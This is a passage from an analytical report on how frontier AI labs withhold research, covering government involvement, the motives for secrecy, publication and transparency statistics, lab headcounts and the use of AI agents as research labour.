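Since the summer of 2026, the US government has been involved in some of these decisions. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with AI companies on testing. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

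VandeHei wrote that the Trump administration then asked the labs to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. Such a request goes further than an embargo because it would stop the research itself, leaving no results to publish later.

Two days later the NSA publicly pushed back on reports that it had asked AI companies to pause encryption research (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. VandeHei attributed the request to the administration and said that the NSA was alarmed, so another part of the government could have made it. Officials may also have expressed concern that some people at the labs took as a request. Without the messages themselves, the report of a pause remains credible but disputed.

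OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in their joint statement, published the day before VandeHei's article, that they had consulted the government on disclosure, which supports part of the story. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their use of this argument suggests that someone had proposed slowing down, although public debate about the NSA's warning that week could also explain it.

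According to VandeHei, the government's role extends beyond cryptography. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of it as proactive. If he is right, outsiders can't tell whether the maker or the government held back a model.

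One government intervention became public in mid-2026, when Anthropic said it had received an order to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. It responded by turning the models off for everyone, according to Sherwood News. Officials cited national security and, by the company's account, gave it verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic played down the weakness and said the same technique could affect other companies' models. The order did not forbid any publication, but it made Anthropic's work less accessible to the foreign nationals on its staff.

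### Telling one motive from another

The table groups the main documented cases by motive and gives the source of the evidence for each. "Misuse" means that members of the public might use a result to do harm, while "national security" covers a government's concerns, such as theft by another state.

| Motive | What the lab withheld | Who gave the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | DeepMind: papers that could help competitors | Anonymous scientists; Hassabis acknowledged commercial pressure in general |
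| Rivals | Anthropic: findings on capabilities | The company, which has also cited a wish not to speed up progress |
| Reputation | DeepMind: comparisons unflattering to Gemini, and papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's models | Anonymous scientists |
| Reputation | OpenAI: research on economic harm | Four anonymous people; the company says it widened the team's scope |
| Misuse | OpenAI: full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities | The company |
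| Misuse | Anthropic and OpenAI: methods for attacking cryptography | Both companies |
| National security | Several labs: further work on encryption | VandeHei; the NSA disputes that it asked for a pause |
| Law | Anthropic: access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The company, citing a government order |

The evidence that labs withhold research to prevent misuse came from the companies, while the evidence that they do so to protect their reputations came from staff. We would expect this whatever the true mix of motives, because a company looks responsible if it says a result is too dangerous to publish and looks bad if it says the result is too embarrassing. Official explanations will therefore understate how often reputation matters, though disgruntled former employees may overstate it.

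A better way to judge a company's motive is to check whether its other choices fit it. A lab worried about misuse should be willing to share a result with people who can fix the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI did so when they told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses and urged everyone to adopt the newer standards. Commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for that case, because the two companies compete directly and still coordinated their announcement.

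A six-month embargo makes sense for a lab protecting its lead, because the lab loses little by publishing a method once its product is on sale or its competitors have caught up. It makes much less sense as protection against misuse, since a dangerous method will usually still be dangerous six months later unless someone uses the time to build a defence.

A lab's concern for its reputation should be visible in which results it publishes. If managers release a favourable comparison and block an unfavourable one made with the same method, neither secrecy about the method nor fear of misuse can explain the difference. The DeepMind scientists described something close to this. Checking for the same pattern at OpenAI would require a list of the economic studies that staff proposed, what each one found and which ones the company published, and only OpenAI has the records to compile it.

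Legal motives are the hardest to document. A company facing copyright claims over its training data has a good reason to describe that data vaguely, but admitting this would help the people suing it. When a technical report describes its data only as public and licensed text, readers can't tell whether the company was keeping details of its training data from competitors or protecting itself from a lawsuit.

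## How much has gone from the published record

Nobody outside a lab can count the papers it decided not to publish. In medicine, sponsors have to register many clinical trials before they enrol patients, so researchers can later check the register for trials whose results never appeared. AI has no such register. The DeepMind scientists who described blocked papers did not name the papers, and only the lab could supply a list.

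Every measure of closure is therefore indirect. Some researchers count what companies still publish, and others check what companies' documents leave out. Most of the counts cover all private employers of AI researchers, and frontier labs are a small part of that group. There seems to be no public count of each frontier lab's papers for 2025 or 2026, the period since the Financial Times reported DeepMind's stricter rules.

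### Company papers among the most cited

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, shows the sharpest fall. For each year from 2021 to 2024, it sorted the 100 most-cited AI publications in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, by their authors' employers. Publications with only industry authors accounted for 17 of the 100 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024.

This drop is probably too large to be chance. If each place on the list had an independent 18% chance of going to an all-industry paper, the average for 2021 and 2022, a year with six or fewer such papers would occur less than once in a thousand years. Papers on a fashionable topic tend to rise together, so the true probability is higher, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

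However, the all-industry count can fall even when companies withhold nothing, because papers that company researchers wrote with academics go into a separate category. This would happen if a Google team that used to write alone started writing with a professor. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, tied with Stanford University for the most, and Microsoft contributed to five. Only six papers were all-industry, so at least one of Google's seven must have had an author from outside industry.

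Some company papers may also have dropped off the list because it has only 100 places and universities elsewhere did better. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of listed papers with an author in China rose from 33 to 41 and the number with an author in Australia rose from 6 to 14, while the number with an author in the United States fell from 64 to 46. The 2024 papers had less time to gather citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the list can shift as more come in. That would distort the comparison only if company papers gather citations more slowly than others, and there is no obvious reason to expect this.

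The timing suggests that labs may have begun to withhold research, since the all-industry count was still rising in 2022 and Dean told Google's staff in February 2023 to hold back their papers. A list of the most-cited work is also more likely to show closure than total output is, because a company worried about rivals would hold back its most useful results first. Researchers worldwide produced about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, and industry accounted for 11.5% of those whose authors' employers Stanford HAI could identify. A lab could withhold its ten best papers of the year without noticeably changing that percentage.

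### Models without code

Companies account for a much larger share of notable AI models than of papers. They made 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. Universities made one on their own and five jointly with companies. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) made 42 of the models, so this count comes closer to describing the frontier labs than any count of papers does.

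The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff hand-pick models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or are highly cited. It can't include models that a lab trained but never announced, and every percentage depends on what Epoch AI considers notable.

Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size, but by 2023 most of the year's notable models came without training code. Training code is the program that turns data into a finished model, so without it outsiders have to reconstruct many small decisions that a paper may not mention. Part of the change could come from industry's share of the list, which has grown steadily over the past decade. If universities are more willing to release code, the proportion of models with code would fall even if no company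 changed its habits. A company that keeps its code can also explain the method well in a paper, so outsiders can still understand the method, though the missing code hampers them.

Missing details can make the public record misleading as well as incomplete. The largest parameter counts that developers report have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI concludes that this probably understates the real growth. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models, so the largest models may be missing from the data. Training compute has kept rising over the same period. Epoch AI can estimate it without the company's help, from the hardware and how long it ran or, if those are unknown, from how well the model performs on tests.

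### Company papers at conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at a few large annual conferences, so several groups have measured companies' presence there. In one of the largest of these studies, Coakley and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model read 56,800 papers presented at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each paper with experiments, the model recorded whether any author worked for a company and which of seven aids to reproduction the paper contained. The researchers labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand and found that the model had classified authors' affiliations correctly about 96% of the time.

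Industry's share of the papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Coakley and colleagues write that fewer industry papers are now appearing, but their evidence is a percentage, and the conferences grew from 4,695 papers in 2019 to 12,026 in 2024. The number of industry papers fell over those five years only if industry's share dropped by more than 60%.

Three other studies cover overlapping ground with different definitions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) looks for papers that acknowledge company funding. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) counts papers co-written by company and academic authors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers language processing, the field that includes the research behind chatbots.

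| Study | Papers | What counts as industry involvement | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 at five AI conferences, 2014–2024 | At least one company author | Peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | 49,811 at ten AI conferences, 1998–2022 | Company funding in the acknowledgements | 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | 20,549 at two AI conferences, 2010–2023 | Company and academic authors together | Rose until 2020–2021, then fell |
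| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language processing, 2000–2024 | At least one company author | Peaked at 36% in 2022, still over a third in 2024 |

Three of the four found a decline that began around 2020 or 2021. The chatbot race came too late to have started it, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT only in late 2022. The rapid growth of university research may have contributed, or an earlier, quieter tightening of the kind Carlini described at DeepMind. Later restrictions may have deepened the decline, but the shares alone don't distinguish their effect from the existing trend.

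Research can also remain public when companies stop publishing it at conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies may be moving to their own channels, and note that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral mostly publish that way already. Work that moves to a company's website loses peer review and may lose detail. Their measure may also miss some industry-funded papers, because it counts only those that acknowledge company funding, and employees may not think to thank their employer.

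The language-processing figures are the best evidence against a general retreat from publishing. This is the part of AI where one would most expect secrecy, yet company researchers were still involved in more than a third of papers in 2024. But of the 16,226 papers with a company author over the whole period, only 1,574, about one in ten, had no academic author. Academics need publications for their careers, so they are likely to choose joint projects that the company will let them publish. The number of joint papers could therefore stay high even if companies withheld more of the work they did alone.

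Conference totals are also a poor guide to how open OpenAI and Anthropic are, because the two labs account for so few of the papers. Yamauchi and Katsurai ranked companies by their joint papers with academics at AAAI and IJCAI, two of the main general AI conferences. Microsoft's research lab in Asia came first with 612 and Alibaba second with 544, while Meta had 98, Google had 57, and Amazon was tenth with 21. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made the top ten, so they had at most 21 each, and together at most about 2% of the 1,919 joint papers. Both could have stopped submitting such papers altogether and the trend would have looked almost the same.

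### Better papers, perhaps because of which ones appear

While industry's share was falling, published papers became easier to check. Of all the experimental papers Coakley and colleagues examined, 8% had at least five of the seven aids to reproduction in 2014, rising to 43% in 2024. The proportion that shared code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%. From this they estimate that outsiders could reproduce about 64% of the 2024 papers, up from 28% a decade earlier. They did not rerun any experiments, and the estimate depends on success rates from a study of only 22 papers.

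Industry papers improved too. They tended to document their work less fully than purely academic papers until 2017, and more fully from 2018. Over the full decade, industry's advantage was small. Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups on each aid at each conference in each year, and industry came out ahead in 200 of the 377 comparisons that weren't ties. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

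A rise in the share of papers that come with code helps the people who read those papers, but it can happen because companies withhold more. Suppose a company's researchers write 100 papers a year, 40 of them with code. Managers then block 50 of the 60 papers without code because those are the closest to a product. The company now publishes 50 papers, and the share with code has risen from 40% to 80% even though it has shared nothing new. A study of only the published papers would report an improvement, even though outsiders can read 50 fewer papers.

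Coakley and colleagues similarly suggest that the remaining industry papers may be "essentially academic research" by people with academic backgrounds, and that companies may share code when it no longer gives them an edge. They did not test this, and selection can't fully explain the improvement, because purely academic papers improved as well. Conference rules don't seem to explain the general improvement either. Four of the five conferences introduced reproducibility checklists and the fifth introduced an optional statement, but documentation then improved faster than before in only 15 of 35 comparisons. It is more plausible that researchers' expectations of each other changed, and that selection added to the improvement in industry papers.

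### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Another approach is to check what a company has disclosed about its best-known model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) does this for 13 developers of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses. It scores each company on 100 points of disclosure. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and training methods; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and the company's policies. The team defined in advance what would count as enough information for each point. One point, for instance, is for disclosing the computing power used in the final training run, and another is for publishing a policy on protecting whistleblowers.

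Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41. IBM came first with 95, the highest score in the Index's three editions, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 66. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and the French company Mistral 18, while xAI and the image company Midjourney came joint last with 14. The published averages imply that Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40. Anthropic scored highest of those four and OpenAI lowest. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, including everything OpenAI disclosed except a reward scheme for people who report flaws and a policy on how long the company keeps users' data.

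The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from a high one.

The average fell 17 points in 2025, from 58 to near its 2023 level of 37, but much of the fall comes from changes in the Index. The 2025 edition added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored poorly. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. The team also replaced many of the questions and made others harder, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less.

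Companies also participated less in the Index. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted their own reports, in which they disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. Only seven submitted reports for the 2025 edition, or 30% of those the team approached, compared with 74% the year before. The team compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Mistral and Anthropic both stopped submitting, but Mistral lost 37 points and Anthropic only five. Declining to submit a report is a kind of closure, though a milder one than withholding research that the company used to publish.

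Meta is a clearer case. It did submit a report, and its score still fell 29 points, from 60 to 31, in the edition that covered Llama 4, which it had released without a technical report. OpenAI also submitted a report and lost 14 points, and Google lost six. The two editions used different sets of questions, so these smaller drops are hard to interpret, especially Google's.

The most reliable way to compare years is to track one piece of information at one company. For its 2024 model, AI21 Labs disclosed the training compute (about 6 × 10²³ calculations), the energy used and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, although its overall score was among the best. The addition of new questions and companies can't explain this change. However, AI21 Labs is not a frontier lab, and a similar item-by-item record for each frontier lab over several years would be more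 useful than the headline average.

The Index's most telling result about research is in a small section called model information. Companies can earn four points there for disclosing a model's basic properties (such as its size), a detailed description of its architecture, any models it derives from, and the computing power and time it needs to perform a set task. Stanford CRFM reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of the four. In 2020, OpenAI had published a table of such details for eight versions of GPT-3. The zeros are better evidence of closure than a fall in the number of papers, because a company certainly knows how large its model is, and a reader can see that the figure is missing.

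None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities, so the doubt about GPT-4's exam scores applies to all their test results.

The total score has serious limits as a measure of research closure, though. More than a third of the points concern use and policy, so a lab could gain points by publishing statistics on its customers while hiding all its scientific discoveries. A hundred excellent papers on how neural networks work could add almost nothing to a lab's score, because few of the points reward research that goes beyond the flagship model. The scores are also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) assessed OpenAI on o3, Google on Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic on Claude 4, and all three companies have since released newer models.

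### When a lab grows but its output does not

There is no list of withheld papers, and a fall in a lab's papers per researcher does not show that the lab has become more secretive. This is true even though individual researchers tend to publish less after joining a company. A simple example shows why.

Suppose a lab has 500 researchers and publishes 250 papers in a year, or one for every two researchers. Over the next few years it doubles its research staff to 1,000 and still publishes 250 papers a year. Output per head has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25. But output per head is the product of two things:

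papers published per researcher = papers finished per researcher × share of finished papers that the lab releases

Outsiders can see how many papers a lab releases, but not how many it finishes. Suppose a lab finishes 300 papers a year and releases 250 of them, or 83%. If it expands and still releases 250, outsiders can't tell whether it has become more secretive. It might now finish 600 papers a year and be much more secretive, releasing 42% of them and withholding 350 instead of 50. Or it might still finish 300 and release the same share as before.

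The larger lab might still finish only 300 papers for ordinary reasons. Many of the new people may be product engineers who don't write papers. Others may have arrived too recently to finish a paper. If the lab's computing power has not doubled as its staff has, each researcher can run fewer experiments. Projects may have grown, so that forty people now write one paper where ten used to. The lab may also have begun to describe its work in technical reports and blog posts, which a count of papers leaves out.

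Published papers per researcher can also understate how closed a lab has become. If better tools let each researcher finish twice as many papers and the lab releases half as large a share of them, the number of published papers per researcher stays the same.

The best evidence would be the lab's own approval records, showing how many papers staff submitted each year and whether managers approved, delayed or refused each one. An outside auditor could use these records to calculate the share released and publish that figure without revealing any research results. The records would miss projects that researchers abandoned because they expected a refusal, so the auditor would also need to ask staff about those.

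Without such records, the most promising test is to compare subjects within one lab. DeepMind's embargo reportedly covers strategic papers on generative AI. If papers per researcher on generative AI fell after the embargo began, while papers per researcher on protein structure held steady, withholding would be a likely cause. If both fell equally, hiring or a shortage of computing power would be a better explanation. The comparison requires knowing how many researchers work on each subject, which labs don't normally publish, and checking that staff in one area weren't moving from papers to products.

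If a lab's papers recorded when the main experiments ended, a six-month embargo would show up as a longer gap between that date and publication. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and an application for a method the company never described in a paper is evidence that the company finished the work and chose not to write it up for researchers. But a company that wants to keep a method secret has good reason not to patent it, so patents would miss the most closely guarded work.

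## How many AI researchers work inside frontier labs

Frontier labs employ roughly 4% of AI researchers outside China, counting anyone with an AI paper, patent or model to their name. If the count includes only people who have helped build one of the most capable models, the labs employ most of them, almost by definition.

### Who counts as a researcher

A broad count includes everyone who has produced visible AI research, such as a paper, patent, dataset or model. It counts a hospital physicist who has published on reading scans and a carmaker's engineer with a patent on lane detection. This is the right count for estimating how much of the world's AI expertise the labs have hired.

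A middle count includes only people who publish at the leading AI conferences. It comes closer to the group that develops new methods.

A narrow count includes only people able to train a frontier model. Much of that skill comes from practice, such as noticing early that a training run on thousands of processors is going wrong. The narrow count matters most for assessing how closed research has become, because these are the people who could start a rival lab or judge from experience whether a company's account of its training is plausible.

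Which companies to count is just as unsettled. Epoch AI's database of companies that develop their own large models has no formal criteria for inclusion. Epoch gives priority to companies that are near the frontier or the most commercially important, and has left out some important ones, such as Alibaba, because too little data is public.

### The broad count

The best figure for the labs' research staff comes from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers through public information. In August 2026 it found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies, as Nolan reported. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff", a title some labs give to both researchers and engineers. It left out managers, executives, interns, non-technical staff and people who deal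 with customers.

Nolan does not list the ten companies. Her article mentions Google DeepMind and nine others that compete with it for staff: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral, ByteDance, Sakana AI of Japan and Sarvam AI of India. These may be the ten, but the matching number could be a coincidence. If they are, the list omits xAI and includes Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, so it would not match the frontier labs exactly.

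Zeki also supplied the figures for the wider field. Stanford HAI used its data to count AI authors and inventors in 21 countries in 2025. The United States had about 220,500, India 50,500, Germany 48,500, the United Kingdom 34,400 and Canada 31,500. With the other 16 countries, the total is about 523,000. The labs' share is then:

20,900 ÷ 523,000 ≈ 4%

This is a ratio of two separate counts, and they don't match in several ways.

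The dates of the two counts differ by up to a year and a half. If the number of authors and inventors grew by 10% in that time, the share would be 3.6%.

Zeki also identified the two groups differently, finding the labs' staff by their job titles and the authors and inventors by their output. An engineer who joined Anthropic from university and has never published could be counted among the staff but not among the authors and inventors. Any list of authors will miss more of a lab's staff as the lab withholds more of its research. But even if none of the 20,900 appeared among the 523,000, adding them to the total would lower the share only to 3.8%.

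Geography matters more, because the staff count covers companies that hire around the world, while the 21 countries exclude China, the largest producer of AI papers. If China had as many AI authors and inventors as the United States, which is only a guess, the total would be about 744,000 and the share 2.8%. A fair comparison would then also have to include the research staff of Chinese labs. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes a larger Zeki dataset, which covers around 800,000 people working in AI in 115 countries, again without China. With that total, the share is 2.6%.

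The true share could be higher, because Zeki relies on public information and may have missed some staff, particularly those with no public profile. If it found only half of the labs' staff, the labs would employ about 8% of the 523,000.

Another error could make the true share lower. The count may not include everyone who has published, such as someone with one minor paper. Stanford HAI labels the group "top AI authors and inventors" in its charts, and Zeki Data describes the people it tracks as having "proven track records" in AI science and engineering.

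Under all these assumptions, the labs' share stays between about 2.5% and 8%. It would be higher within the United States, where several of the largest labs have their headquarters, but even if all 20,900 people worked there, they would equal only 9.5% of the country's AI authors and inventors.

Most AI researchers in industry don't work at a frontier lab, so statistics about industry as a whole are a poor guide to how many people those labs employ. By 2019, industry already employed about 68% of AI researchers in the United States. Applying that percentage to the 2025 count gives about 150,000 people. If all of Zeki's 20,900 were in the United States, they would make up 14% of that group, and at least six out of seven industry researchers would work for someone else, such as a bank, a drug company or a start-up. This calculation combines two definitions of a researcher and figures from two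 dates, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

### Conference authors and people who can train a frontier model

There seems to be no public count of conference authors by employer that would give the labs' share under the middle definition. Studies of company research at conferences count papers, which doesn't give the number of researchers because a paper can have one author or fifty, and a productive researcher may co-write ten in a year. Counting people would mean listing every author of a year's papers, merging different spellings of the same name, and recording each person's employer at the time.

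Even a careful count of this kind would be misleading about the labs. If a lab told its staff to stop submitting papers, its share of conference authors would fall even if nobody left. A low share could mean that the lab employs few leading researchers, or that it employs many but doesn't let them publish.

Counting PhDs is a rough substitute, because researchers still have them after their company stops publishing. Stanford HAI gives the percentage of AI authors and inventors with a PhD in each country, from 18% in Brazil to 51% in the United Kingdom. Multiplying each percentage by the country's number of such people, then adding the results, gives about 194,000 PhD holders. If all 20,900 people Zeki counted at the labs had PhDs, they would equal about 11% of that total. Many lab engineers don't have a PhD, so the labs' share of AI PhDs is probably lower, unless Zeki missed a large part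 of their staff.

The nearest thing to data on the narrow count is AI Moneyball (Zeki Data, 2025), a briefing that identified the top 2,000 people behind the most powerful frontier models made outside China and compared them with 30,000 others with the same areas of expertise. Nearly all of the 2,000 must have worked at a frontier lab at the time, because those labs build such models. They amount to about 0.4% of the 523,000 authors and inventors and less than a tenth of the 20,900 research staff, so most research staff at the labs may not belong to the narrow group either.

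But 2,000 is a round number that Zeki probably chose as a cut-off, in which case it doesn't measure how many people are able to train a frontier model. Few people outside the labs have had the chance to try, and some of the comparison group of 30,000 might succeed if they had the money and computers. If all of them could, the 2,000 with experience would be only 6% of the 32,000 people able to train one.

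| Definition | Who it includes | Share inside frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Anyone with AI papers, patents, datasets or models | About 4%; roughly 2.5% to 8% under other assumptions |
| Middle | Authors at leading AI conferences | No data; at most about 11% of people with AI doctorates, if Zeki's staff count is complete |
| Narrow | People able to train a frontier model | Unknown; nearly all of those who have already done so worked at a lab at the time |

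### Why company headcounts are too high

Journalists often report a lab's total number of employees, which includes people who are not researchers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figure from the company's filing for its stock market listing. That equals a quarter of the research staff that Zeki found at its ten companies combined, but most of the 5,300 are probably not researchers.

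Job postings give some idea of what share of lab staff do research. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the open positions at several labs in early March 2026. Research accounted for only 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, at 31% for Anthropic and 28% for OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Many of these jobs are technical, including engineers who help customers use AI, so anyone counting researchers by job title alone could easily include some of them by mistake.

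If 12% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked in research, it would have about 640 researchers. This estimate is unreliable, partly because job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire next, while its existing staff were hired over earlier years, when research probably made up a larger share of hiring. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. And a "research" category may leave out many of the engineers whom Zeki counts.

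Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI's database counts full-time permanent staff, using company statements and press reports. For Google, it counts only staff at DeepMind, the main AI division. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, whose counterparts at Google work outside DeepMind. The Google figure may leave out people who work on AI in other divisions. Companies differ in how much work they give to contractors, whom the database doesn't count.

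Headcounts reported in the news can also be months old, as Epoch AI noted in an analysis of revenue per employee. Where it had no recent number for OpenAI or Anthropic, it assumed that staff had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. This is reasonable for a company that grows steadily, but Anthropic's size has changed so quickly that a few months make a large difference.

Company totals show that change better. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, evidently from 2023, reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 people to 300 since the start of the year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and grew more than fivefold in the following 21 months.

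### How fast the research staff is growing

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. If *g* is the yearly growth rate written as a decimal, the time it takes for the staff to double is:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

For Anthropic this is 0.6931 ÷ 0.9243, or 0.75 years.

| Lab | Growth in research staff per year | Doubling time | People hired for each departure |
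|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 9 months | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 97% | 12 months | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | Not reported | Not known | 3 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 2 years 11 months | About 12 (second quarter of 2023), about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

OpenAI and Anthropic started with far fewer people, so DeepMind's 27% growth may have added a comparable number. Zeki also found that research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23% a year since 2022, though growth in hiring isn't directly comparable with growth in staff. If the labs' research staff grow faster than the number of AI authors and inventors worldwide, which seems likely, the 4% share will rise.

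Anthropic's research staff seem to have grown more slowly than the rest of the company. Its total headcount rose about 62-fold, from 85 at the start of 2023 to 5,300 in September 2026. If the research staff grew at Zeki's rate of 152% a year throughout that period, their number rose 32-fold and their share of employees roughly halved. The advertisements for sales staff are consistent with a falling research share.

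A fast-growing company can have a high ratio of hires to departures even if a fair number of people leave, because it hires so many. The departure rate can be estimated from the ratio and the company's growth. If a company hires *r* people for each one who leaves, its growth is hires minus departures, so departures equal growth divided by (*r* − 1). By this calculation, Anthropic would lose about 7% of its starting staff each year (152% divided by 21), and OpenAI about 21% (97% divided by 4.7). These percentages are rough because they combine growth rates averaged over several years with ratios for 2025. They still suggest that Anthropic's staff are less likely to leave, and that fast hiring isn't the only reason its ratio is high.

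### Whom Google DeepMind has lost

DeepMind is still growing, hiring about two people for each one who leaves. But in 2022–23 it made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki tracked across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, and by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Zeki recorded no steeper fall for any major lab in any region. This doesn't necessarily mean that DeepMind hired fewer people, because its competitors were hiring many more.

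Most of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026 went to other frontier labs: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These moves don't change the total number of researchers at frontier labs. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left DeepMind for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

Others left the large labs altogether. Jeff Dean, who had told Google's staff in 2023 to hold back their papers, left in August 2026 after 27 years to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, founded Ineffable Intelligence, now worth $5.1 billion. A count of ten large companies no longer includes people like these, but they still know how to train a model, so the narrow group is gradually spreading beyond the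 established labs.

Zeki reports that DeepMind suffered a net loss in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. These percentages don't show that the number of specialists fell, because that also depends on how many people left and joined. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost. It may still have lost more experience than it gained, but the percentages don't measure that.

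The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had moved most of the paper's authors to other work during the previous year, including work on Gemini.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's position worsened as it tightened its publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. Some people did leave over publishing, but there were other causes in the same years. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. The most popular destination was Anthropic, which holds back its own research on capabilities, and this also counts against Hurd's explanation. Researchers who cared most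 about publishing would more likely have gone to a university.

### AI agents as research labour

Headcount is a good measure of a lab's research effort only while people do most of the work, and AI agents have begun to do more of it. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the agents' running time with the working time of its research staff. The agents' total was smaller until June 2026, but by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

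The median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software, noticed that the median levelled off at around $150 to $165 in early July and then climbed steeply. His best guess was that staff had been given the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about once a month. The number of researchers, by comparison, doubles about once a year.

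Anthropic has published a similar figure. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. This figure covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff, and the two companies may measure an agent's hours differently, so it does not show that Anthropic had automated twice as much research as OpenAI.

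An hour of agent work is also not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, because an agent can write code much faster than a person but may spend hours on an approach that an experienced researcher would drop in minutes. According to OpenAI's data, over the previous six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

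The effect on the labs' share depends on *q*, the value of a day of agent work relative to a day of a researcher's work. With 3.1 agent-days per human day, each researcher does the work of 1 + 3.1*q* people, which is 1.3 people if *q* is 0.1 and about 2.6 if *q* is 0.5. If all ten companies in Zeki's count used agents as heavily as OpenAI and nobody else used them, the labs' share of the world's AI research labour would rise from 4% to nearly 10% with *q* at 0.5, or to about 15% with *q* at 1.

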